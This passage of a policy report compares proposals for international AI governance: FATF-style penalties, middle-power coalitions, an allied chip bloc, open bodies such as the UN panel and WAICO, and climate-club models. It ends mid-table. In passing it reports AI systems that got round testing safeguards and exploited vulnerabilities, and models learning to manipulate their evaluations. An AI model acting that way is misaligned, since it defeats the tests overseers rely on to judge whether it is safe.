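Much of the later discussion has been about the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Trager and colleagues used as one of their models. It sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and puts countries with weak controls on a grey list or a black list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they caution that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

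In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes adapting this approach to AI. Wagman, who chaired the FATF's Risk Group, wants independent panels to judge companies and states by results. States that comply would gain market access, and those that don't would face rising costs. Unlike Eva B and co-authors, Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, with a wider coalition such as the G20 adding pressure.

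In September, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) added a list of warning signs, including AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research and models getting better at manipulating their evaluations. Governments would agree beforehand which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appeared. These terms resemble the red lines in the middle-power plan, except that both great powers would have to accept them at the start.

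A 2021 International Monetary Fund study, cited by the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), found that FATF grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Yet the burden falls mostly on weaker states. After Kenya and Namibia joined the grey list in 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on it were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*. A threat that worries Kenya's finance ministry may have little effect on the United States, whose banks and currency are part of the reason other countries fear a listing. The Responsible AI Institute sees the FATF as an attractive model but doubts that its system of assessing and listing countries would transfer easily to AI.

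Trade agreements offer a more modest route. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, describes how Southeast Asian states are including AI rules in their Digital Economy Framework Agreement. A country that breaks such rules can lose trade privileges, which gives it a stronger incentive to comply than a voluntary pledge would. Regional groups can move quickly because their members are few and have similar views, but this also means they put little pressure on a great power outside the group.

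### Pressing members one at a time

The main objection to the middle-power plan is that even if members impose penalties together, a great power can choose which of them to retaliate against. A commenter in the online discussion pointed out that the United States could press members individually and make leaving early attractive, and that China has its own methods. A great power could threaten one country with tariffs and offer another access to its best AI models. In 2025, the United States used threats of this kind against governments that backed a charge on shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization.

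Middle powers are easy to pressure because they depend on the great powers for so much. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column by Gideon Rachman, says this dependence is already dangerous and predicts that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make it worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more hopefully that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by acting together, though none can match American or Chinese AI alone. The objection is that a great power would try to stop them from cooperating.

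The 20% thresholds may even help Washington and Beijing. Signatories pay nothing before the agreement takes effect, but the two powers can use the delay to try to dissuade the countries whose signatures matter most. Persuading India to stay out would remove the two easiest routes in the table. The EU is also vulnerable because its sanctions normally need the unanimous consent of 27 governments, so a great power might have to win over only one to block the later penalties.

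Many middle powers also have good reasons to look for a separate deal. Winter-Levy recommends that they find a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, so that the United States hesitates to cut them off. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to secure access to frontier AI and build industries that complement it, such as robotics and semiconductors. A government that followed this advice would have more to contribute to a coalition, but would also be offered more to leave.

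A co-author of the proposal agreed that this was a good point that the first version had not dealt with, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. These might hold a coalition together once it had formed, but they would make governments more cautious about signing, and the remaining members would have to punish a former partner that now had a great power's protection. The enforcement rule from Trager and colleagues would help a little, because a government could not quietly stop applying the penalties without first changing its laws. Even so, Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets might set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

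The reply relied more on leaders' conviction. It held that a trade concession wouldn't tempt leaders who believed that even the best outcome of the race would end their state's independence. That is probably true of leaders who hold the belief firmly. But the coalition needs members with a fifth of the world's population, and some of the governments it has to recruit may care more about access to AI than about stopping it. Governments also change, and a new one may accept the concession. A fund to compensate members that suffer retaliation would make the coalition less dependent on what each leader believes.

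### When superintelligence looks close

Eva B and co-authors concede that the plan may fail if it starts too late. Once great powers believe that superintelligence is within reach, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation might not stop them. The commenter expected this to happen if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The author who replied found that reasonable, but suggested that economic measures might still slow the programmes and that the right of self-defence was available in such a case.

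In the race model, the penalty needed to make holding back the better choice rises with the gap between the prizes for first and second. If the first prize goes from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, the penalty has to exceed 24.5 instead of 2. The coalition can't keep raising its penalties to match, because once it has stopped all trade it has no further economic pressure to apply.

Starting early is therefore essential, but that is also when governments have the least reason to accept the burden. Leaders signed the September 2026 call after AI systems had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Further incidents might persuade middle powers to go beyond a joint appeal. But an incident that shows how dangerous AI has become can also show leaders in Washington and Beijing how powerful it is.

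## The case for an allied bloc that restricts rivals' access to AI chips

Supporters of the third view want the United States to lead a coalition, rather than have middle powers form one to pressure both the United States and China. The United States and its allies would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, build the strongest AI themselves, and offer China a deal once it had little hope of catching up.

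An allied bloc would be easier to start than a US-China ban or a middle-power coalition. The core members are already allies, they control most of the chip supply chain, and the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Members would also keep developing AI, so they would give up much less than under a ban. Bringing in China later would be harder, because China would have to respond to falling behind by accepting the offer.

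### What each proposal asks and offers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) suggested a similar alliance with firmer duties for its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) analysed a Secure Chips Agreement and a separate partnership in which allied governments and companies would build frontier AI together.

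| Proposal | Who can join | What members promise | Offer to outsiders | When a rival could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entente | Democracies, then a widening group of supporters | Secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly, keep key inputs from adversaries | A share of AI's benefits in return for supporting the coalition | When it stops competing with the democracies |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its democratic allies at first | Regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, stop non-members from undercutting either promise | The benefits of safe AI | No set date; in principle, when it accepts the same duties |
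| Secure Chips Agreement | States that meet international safety and security standards | Track advanced chips and refuse to export large quantities to states that fail the standards | Access to chips once they comply | When members judge that it complies |
| Allied partnership | The United States, democratic allies and leading companies | Share costs and resources under strict security | Information about the project, and perhaps inspections | Probably never as a partner; it could sign separate agreements |

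Amodei's coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger opponent. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

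O'Keefe's proposal takes its name from the same programme. Its export controls on chips and cloud computing protect its other promises, because a country that tried to attract AI companies with weaker rules could not get the hardware. The controls therefore matter for safety as well as trade. By contrast, the entente Amodei described in 2024 set no rules for the coalition's own developers.

The Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not accept international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would write equivalent safeguards for AI and monitor compliance. Members would first register each advanced chip, then audit the companies that handled it, and later require security features such as location checks. Once these measures were in place, members would use access to chips to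 make other states follow the agency's safeguards.

Belfield thinks such a bloc would need only five chip-producing economies to take part actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their threat to restrict access would take effect quickly because AI chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile. Scher and colleagues worry more about old chips, but they want to hold every country below a fixed limit on training, while Belfield wants to keep unsafe projects away from a frontier that keeps moving.

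China would have a way to regain access to AI chips, which the present controls do not give it. But Belfield expects the agency to begin as a group of American allies without China, so China would need the approval of inspectors its rivals had appointed. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large importers of chips, might also resent the arrangement. Belfield replies that the controls already divide the world in this way and have enough support in both American parties to last. The assumption that this support will last looks weaker since President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

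The allied partnership would go further by taking over the largest training runs. Belfield estimates that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Allies could help provide the money, chips and electricity. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more get earlier access and more of the work. Private developers would join because chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it.

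Washington would make the final decisions, and the computers would be in the United States. Allies could raise objections or leave, but would probably have no vote. Belfield rates the partnership as safer, more legitimate and less likely to lead to conflict than either private companies or a purely American project, but less feasible than both. These are judgements about an untried project, and the safety rating depends on the allies having enough influence to stop a reckless decision.

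China could not join the partnership because the risk of espionage would be too high. The partners could instead tell China when large training runs would take place, share edited safety assessments and possibly admit inspectors. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project, since an American president would struggle to plan such an attack without the allies and companies noticing.

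### How Amodei's terms have changed

The entente offered every adversary a way to join, but by January 2026 the emphasis had moved towards containment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and argued that a coalition with the strongest AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. His main exception was biological weapons, because he argued that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

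In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) renewed the offer of membership and set out members' duties in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate their responses to unemployment and adopt compatible safety rules. Under those rules, as summarised in Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), independent assessors would test powerful models, and governments could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. These duties bring the entente much closer to Chips for Peace.

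The coalition would start with democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but argues that the coalition would be worth building even if some governments never did.

One of those standards, that members must reject AI-powered repression, makes entry harder for China than it was in 2024. Amodei's January essay describes China as a high-tech surveillance state that already uses AI against the Uyghurs, so Beijing would have to change how it governs as well as how it develops AI. The June essay also says that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. It is hard to see how the coalition could respect China's authority while enforcing the ban on repression.

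### What the allies could demand

The bloc would also have to keep its members. Dutch and South Korean companies would lose sales to China, and their governments would depend on American AI that Washington could withhold. The June order that temporarily cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models came a day after Amodei published the essay about sharing AI's benefits with allies, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

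Forethought advises middle powers to support the United States against China and to demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. Middle powers' companies should get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces should get comparable access. The argument assumes that the winner is uncertain, because the United States has a reason to grant this access if it might lose to China without allied chips, equipment and diplomatic support.

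Middle powers could strengthen their position by hosting data centres and investing in AI companies, so that American firms would lose money if Washington cut off its allies. Their strongest threat is to supply China instead. Forethought recognises that this is far outside normal politics, but sees no credible alternative, since China is the only other country with frontier AI.

The threat is more credible from some countries than from others. The Netherlands could sell lithography machines to China and withstand the dispute with Washington. Taiwan could hardly turn to a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection. Belfield considers a less drastic option, in which the allies build frontier AI together without the United States, but points out that it has the same weakness. Forethought's plan also makes the bloc less reliable for Washington,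 because the allies secure their place by threatening to give China the inputs that the bloc exists to withhold.

The allies' leverage would shrink as American AI improved, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need their factories. Forethought therefore suggests late-stage "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access, and designing superintelligence to refuse orders to crush middle powers. Forethought acknowledges that the second idea might require the United States to hand military and political power permanently to AI, and that other countries would find it very hard to verify. Access contracts and local data centres look much more achievable, if the allies negotiate them while the United States still needs their help.

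### Would a weaker China accept?

The race model from the start of this report gives the argument some support. The winner's prize is 10 and the loser's is 2. If the bloc keeps building AI whatever China does, the shared harm is the same either way, so only the prizes affect China's choice. Racing is then worth 2 plus 8 times China's chance of winning. With even odds, the bloc would have to offer China more than 6 to stop. If the bloc's lead cut China's chance to 12%, an offer worth 3 would be enough.

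China would also have to believe the offer. Once it had stopped competing, it would have little power to punish the bloc for breaking its promise. If a broken promise left China with nothing, an offer worth 6 would be attractive only if China saw roughly an even chance that the bloc would keep its word, and an offer worth 4 only if it saw about a three in four chance. A larger lead for the bloc makes racing less attractive to China, but it also makes it easier for the bloc to break its promises later.

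China would gain less from stopping than it would under a US-China ban, because the bloc would keep building AI, and China would suffer along with everyone else if the bloc lost control of it. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* makes this danger its main objection to the strategy, arguing that nobody wins a race to build AI that nobody knows how to control. The entente's supporters would answer that a safe lead gives the bloc time for safety work, but that is plausible only if the bloc uses the time. Even with China two years behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other, so the lead would need to come with rules like O'Keefe's or a single project like Belfield's.

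Instead of accepting terms or losing the race, a rival might try to coerce the leader. Belfield writes that a state that cannot win may turn to sanctions, cyberattacks, blockades or even military strikes. China could restrict rare earths, or blockade Taiwan and cut off most of the world's advanced chips. In the June essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and in the January essay he warns that powerful AI might find ways to defeat nuclear deterrence. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to act before the gap opened.

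### How large the lead would be

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI. Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to be most productive when the American lead is large. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them, which is a reason to check its estimate.

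The paper cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. How long a lead that buys depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less. If computing power were the only difference between the two sides, the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier would imply:

| Yearly fall in computation needed to match a given capability | Lead from 11 times the computing power |
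|---|---|
| 3-fold | 26 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

So Anthropic's range is reasonable if progress is fairly slow, and optimistic if MIRI's newer estimates are right. The faster rates partly reflect developers copying what others have done, which is why Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic also argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. This could make the lead longer than the table implies, especially if AI systems do more of the research.

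A lead of seven to ten months would still be useful for testing a model before release, but it is much less likely to persuade China that it has lost. China would have to stay behind long enough to give up hope, while the bloc still wanted its cooperation enough to make a generous offer.

### Racing harder and building its own chips

Pressure from the bloc may make China try harder to build advanced AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like aggression to another and start an arms race. The objection is strongest if, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, China is not yet racing towards superintelligence, because the bloc itself would then be starting the race.

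Anthropic replies that the competition already exists and that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, because both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Sebastian Mallaby argues nearly the opposite in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He notes that the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly, and concludes that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might make the world more stable. Amodei's January essay accepts that powers with comparable AI might hold each other in check, but warns that each could still use it to repress its own people. That risk is a serious reason to want China behind, but it does not make China more willing to negotiate.

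Denying China chips may also encourage it to build its own supply chain, which would weaken the bloc's main threat each year. Anthropic answers that Beijing began large industrial programmes to do this years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind without the best lithography machines. Belfield likewise thought that self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls caused China's effort, but the controls can still make Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips that are worse than Nvidia's.

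Another version of the reply creates a problem for the entente. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the CCP seeks "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. If that is true, China would keep building its own chips even if the controls were eased, but it would also be unlikely to accept permanent second place in return for access to the bloc's AI. The bloc can expect a deal only if it assumes that Beijing's aims are more flexible than he claims.

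### An offer that looks like surrender

Some of the entente's supporters describe the deal in terms that Beijing would find very hard to accept. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) wants democracies to offer China the civilian benefits of AI if it ends its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democracy.

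Corr's reading claims more about territory than Amodei's text does, but it follows the text closely on censorship. In the 2024 essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will provide AI services that autocracies cannot block, and he imagines every dissident carrying an AI as skilled as the organisers who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's leaders could reasonably conclude that accepting the benefits would end their rule. In the race model, they might prefer losing the race to accepting an offer that would make them lose power, however much it would help the Chinese public.

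A supporter might reply that the benefits could be so large that the public, or later leaders, would insist on taking them. That could happen, but it might take decades, and the bloc is planning around a lead of a year or two. Amodei gives a more practical answer in his June essay, arguing that a strong coalition could contain the governments that refused. In that case the bloc would be managing without China, and its strategy would not limit what China built with the chips it had.

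If the bloc wants China to join, the Secure Chips Agreement has the most promising terms, because it requires safe AI development and inspections but not a different political system. Its members would have to let China help write the standards and then keep selling it chips as long as it complied. They would therefore give up the technological lead that Amodei wants the bloc to protect.

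## The case for bodies open to every state, with few obligations

The fourth view is that governments should start with bodies that any state can join with few obligations. A joint halt, a coalition's limits and an allied bloc's inspections all require a great power to make a large concession before it has much reason to trust anyone. Members of an open body would agree on the facts about AI, get used to meeting and reporting, and develop common technical standards. Binding limits could follow once the states that would have to accept them are members.

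Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed an early version of the idea, an International Panel on AI Safety modelled on the UN's climate panel. Its scientists would assess AI's capabilities and dangers without political interference, and their work might lead to further cooperation.

In the race model, a government that sees little danger keeps racing even if its rival holds back. A scientific assessment that both sides trust might lead that government to hold back too, without any penalty or payment, by raising its estimate of the shared harm. But the same assessment might also raise both governments' estimates of AI's value. If the first prize rises from 10 to 30, the harm needed to make restraint stable rises from 2 to 7. Shared science therefore helps only if the perceived danger grows enough to outweigh the perceived prize.

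Common standards could also make a later treaty easier to comply with, since a company that already tests its models in the agreed way would have little to change when testing becomes compulsory. Fernández (2026) argues in *Can Multilateralism's Legitimacy Crisis Be Fixed with More Representation?* that wider representation improves compliance, which is a reason to include poorer countries from the start.

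### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in a resolution that passed without a vote. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research in an annual report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where all 193 UN members can discuss AI policy. Neither can require anything of a government, and both cover only civilian AI.

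The United States opposed them anyway. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia. An Associated Press report in Newsday noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

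The American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN against trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might become. That worry counts against the fourth view, because the promise of deeper obligations later gives a government that opposes them a reason to stay out now.

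China voted for the panel and urged it to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI) as a "core issue". China gave up little by supporting the panel, since it does not restrict what Chinese companies do and many developing countries want the same help.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its main warning, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), was that governments that wait for firm evidence about AI may lose their chance to use it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel has therefore given governments a reason to act quickly, although the process it belongs to is slow. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the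 Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first Dialogue met in Geneva a few days after the report's release and ended with a call for inclusive global governance, and that new co-chairs were preparing the second by November.

### The AI summits

Governments have also held four large AI summits outside the UN. Each produced a voluntary declaration.

| Summit | Countries that signed | Main subject | United States | China |
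|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Serious risks from frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27, plus the EU | Safety, including thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Access to AI and its economic benefits | Signed | Signed |

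The Seoul statement came closest to setting a limit, because its signatories agreed to work out the points at which an AI system's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign. The New Delhi declaration promoted voluntary projects, and China and the United States both signed it, even though the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. A government's signature on such a text is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a real restriction.

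The summits gained members partly by shifting their focus from safety toward spreading AI's benefits. Singh (2026), writing for Carnegie India, credits the New Delhi meeting with establishing that spreading these benefits is a legitimate basis for cooperation and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. That is a reasonable demand from countries with few AI systems of their own to make safe. As a result, however, the forum with the most signatories now concentrates less on the risks that would justify restraint by the United States and China.

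### The network of safety institutes

Several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, ten members launched an international network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their researchers test models together and compare methods, but the network cannot make a member adopt its findings.

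The network has continued since the change of government in Washington, but with a different emphasis. In 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network dropped "safety" from its title. China is not a member, although Chinese organisations formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, the same year.

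A body could include China without its members sharing everything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risk to national security depends on the area of research. They suggest that verification methods and shared protocols are promising areas for cooperation. This work would also be useful under any of the other three approaches, because rivals cannot check compliance with a limit until they agree on how to measure it.

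### The Council of Europe convention

Only one of these arrangements, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, creates binding duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), governments must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Each government can apply the convention's rules to private companies or choose other measures that serve the same purpose.

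The convention exempts national security, defence, and most research and development, so a country could ratify it and still train the world's most powerful model for its army.

The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. But the Biden administration signed for the United States, and the country has not ratified the convention. In June 2025, the European Commission moved the EU towards its equivalent of ratification with *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). China did not take part in the negotiations, and could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

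### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Chinese officials said at the time that it would be open to any willing government and begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

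Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

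WAICO has a council and a secretariat. India's World lists its tasks as capacity-building, technical standards, open-source AI and coordination with the UN. None of these tasks would stop a member from training a dangerous model. The United States and the EU are not members. Ludovika attributes the American absence to Washington's opposition to AI regulation, and the EU's absence to its having a binding AI law that is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO.

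### Membership and obligation

| Body | Membership | What it can require | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, reporting to all UN members | Nothing | Voted against the appointments | Voted for them |
| Global Dialogue | Open to 193 states | Nothing | Objected to it | Supports UN-led governance |
| AI summits | From 28 to more than 80 countries | Nothing; declarations are voluntary | Signed three of four | Signed three of four |
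| Institutes' network | Ten founding members | Nothing; members cooperate on testing | Founding member | Outside |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members, states that helped negotiate it, and others by invitation | Protection of rights, with exemptions for security and defence | Signed, not ratified | Outside |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | No announced limits on AI development | Outside | Sponsor; first to ratify |

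People often describe international bodies as either wide but weak or narrow but strong. Wide AI bodies do tend to be weak, but nothing in the table is both narrow and strong. The institutes' network has few members and cannot bind them, and the Council of Europe convention has binding rules that do not address the AI race. The record so far therefore cannot show how many states would join a strong agreement.

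China stays out of the institutes' network, though joining would commit it to nothing, and the United States stays out of WAICO, though joining would commit it to very little. This casts doubt on the idea that rivals will join any body that requires little of them. Who sponsors a body and which government is in power seem to matter at least as much as what the body requires.

### Rival sponsors

Competition between sponsors gives poorer states more to choose from. China offers training, infrastructure and open-source AI, and Just Security describes how Beijing contrasts its support for multilateral cooperation with American export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes an American approach that relies on private companies and alliances among democracies. Its main offer is American chips, models and cloud services for sale. The UN offers an equal seat and independent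 science, and Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to widen access to AI. For a government with little money and few engineers, China's offer may be the easiest to use, if Beijing delivers it.

Most countries have not yet had to choose between these offers. Kenya helped found both the institutes' network and WAICO, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention and then the WAICO agreement. Membership therefore does not split neatly into two camps, although India's World describes WAICO as having no Western or strongly Western-aligned members.

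States can belong to several bodies because none demands loyalty. That would change if a coalition required its members to stop trading AI with China. Four populous countries could help a middle-power coalition reach its population threshold without India, and three of them, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, are WAICO founders. These three could still sign, but they would risk losing whatever China had promised them.

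India did not join the July signing. Kapoor and Saad think WAICO makes AI blocs built around the United States and China more plausible. They see a dilemma for countries like India that lack their own advanced AI but fear depending on someone else's. This dilemma gives India a reason to keep its options open, and other governments a reason to keep seeking its support.

The same competition makes it harder to bring the great powers together. Washington is unlikely to let an organisation based in Shanghai set rules for American companies, and Beijing has little reason to accept standards written by a network that excludes it. The UN is the most neutral of the sponsors, but the United States has rejected its role. The rival sponsors have so far drawn in smaller states, while the United States and China deal with each other elsewhere, including in direct talks.

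### Whether weak bodies become stronger

Critics of the fourth view say that weak bodies usually stay weak, and the record of the AI summits supports this. In 2023, governments warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 many agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, but by 2026 they were promoting voluntary projects on access and growth. The number of signatories had roughly tripled by then, though their obligations had not grown. GPPi also cites a count of over 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of which are non-binding.

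A weak body can also make a strong one less likely. A minister who has signed a declaration can tell voters that the government is acting, and officials who spend the year preparing for summits have less time to negotiate a more demanding agreement. This effect is difficult to measure for AI, since nobody knows what governments would have done without the summits.

Supporters reply that some framework treaties, which set out general aims and leave the details for later, did acquire binding protocols. The best-known example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which led to the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years later. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also lets its members add protocols, and in 1995 they used one to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers. The United States and China both accepted it. But the convention's members began discussing autonomous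 weapons in 2014 and had not agreed on a protocol by the end of 2025. The major armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas several of them expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, and frontier AI is much more like the latter.

The law of the sea has succeeded more slowly. Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. A further agreement under it, to protect marine life on the high seas, reached the 60 ratifications it needed in September 2025, according to AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025), and took effect the following January, more than 43 years after the convention was adopted. The United States still has not joined the convention. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* links the country's absence from the convention's seabed authority to the lack of weighted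 voting. By contrast, the United States and China both belong to ITER, a fusion research project that weights votes and requires unanimity on many issues. A powerful AI body would probably need similar protections for the great powers, which would reduce the equality that attracts smaller states.

A protocol binds only the states that ratify it. If an open body did produce a serious limit on AI, the United States and China would have to decide again whether to join, and the original body's light obligations would no longer make that decision easier. By then, years of shared assessments might have changed what they believed about the danger, but they might also have left the body. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from dozens of international bodies, including the climate panel that inspired the UN's panel on AI.

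Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is more hopeful about scientific panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke thinks the work on climate and biodiversity shows that science can spur countries to act together when a panel is both independent and politically legitimate, but that panels wither when they lose this balance. Without American support, the AI panel will find it harder to gain legitimacy in the United States, where its advice matters most.

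Open bodies cost little enough to be worth keeping even if they never lead to stronger obligations on their own. A serious AI accident could make both great powers want limits quickly, and negotiators would then save time if scientists had already agreed on how to test for dangerous capabilities. But this case for the fourth view depends on an outside event changing the two governments' minds, because the bodies offer almost nothing to a great power that joins and cannot penalise one that refuses.

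## When do trade penalties make states join? Models of treaty membership

Bodies open to every state cannot make staying outside costly. A coalition with trade penalties could, and its supporters expect the cost to rise until the United States and China join. Economists have tested this idea most thoroughly for climate change, where a state outside an agreement can sell its goods to the members and still benefit from the milder climate the members pay for. Their models give conflicting answers, mainly because they differ on what happens when outsiders retaliate.

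The best-known model is economist Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each club member would charge its own polluters at least an agreed carbon price, a fee for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Nordhaus begins with what a government does when there is no agreement. Its country's welfare, *W*, is its output, minus the cost of cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers from climate change:

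*W* = *θQ* − *αμ*²*θQ* − *γθE*

Here *Q* is world output and *θ* is the state's share of it. The state cuts a fraction *μ* of its emissions, and *α* sets how expensive the cuts are. Because *μ* is squared, each further cut costs more than the one before. *E* is world emissions, and *γ* is the harm one more tonne does to the world. The state bears only its share *θ* of the harm from emissions, and most of those emissions come from other countries.

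A government that maximises *W* cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm that tonne does at home. It therefore sets a carbon price of *θγ*, its share of world output times the global damage per tonne. If the global damage is $25 per tonne, a state with a tenth of world output charges $2.50. Ten states of equal size would each charge a tenth of the price that would be best for them as a group. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price is about 12% of the best price for the group.

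Two states can improve on this by forming a coalition. Each then counts the other's damage as well as its own, so both double their price. A larger coalition would cut more, but its members would also have more reason to leave. The table applies the payoffs from the model in *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider 2017) to ten identical states. Each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every state, wherever it happens, and a state pays half the square of its own cuts. An outsider cuts one unit, while a member cuts as many units as the coalition has members.

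| Coalition members | A member's payoff if it stays | Its payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
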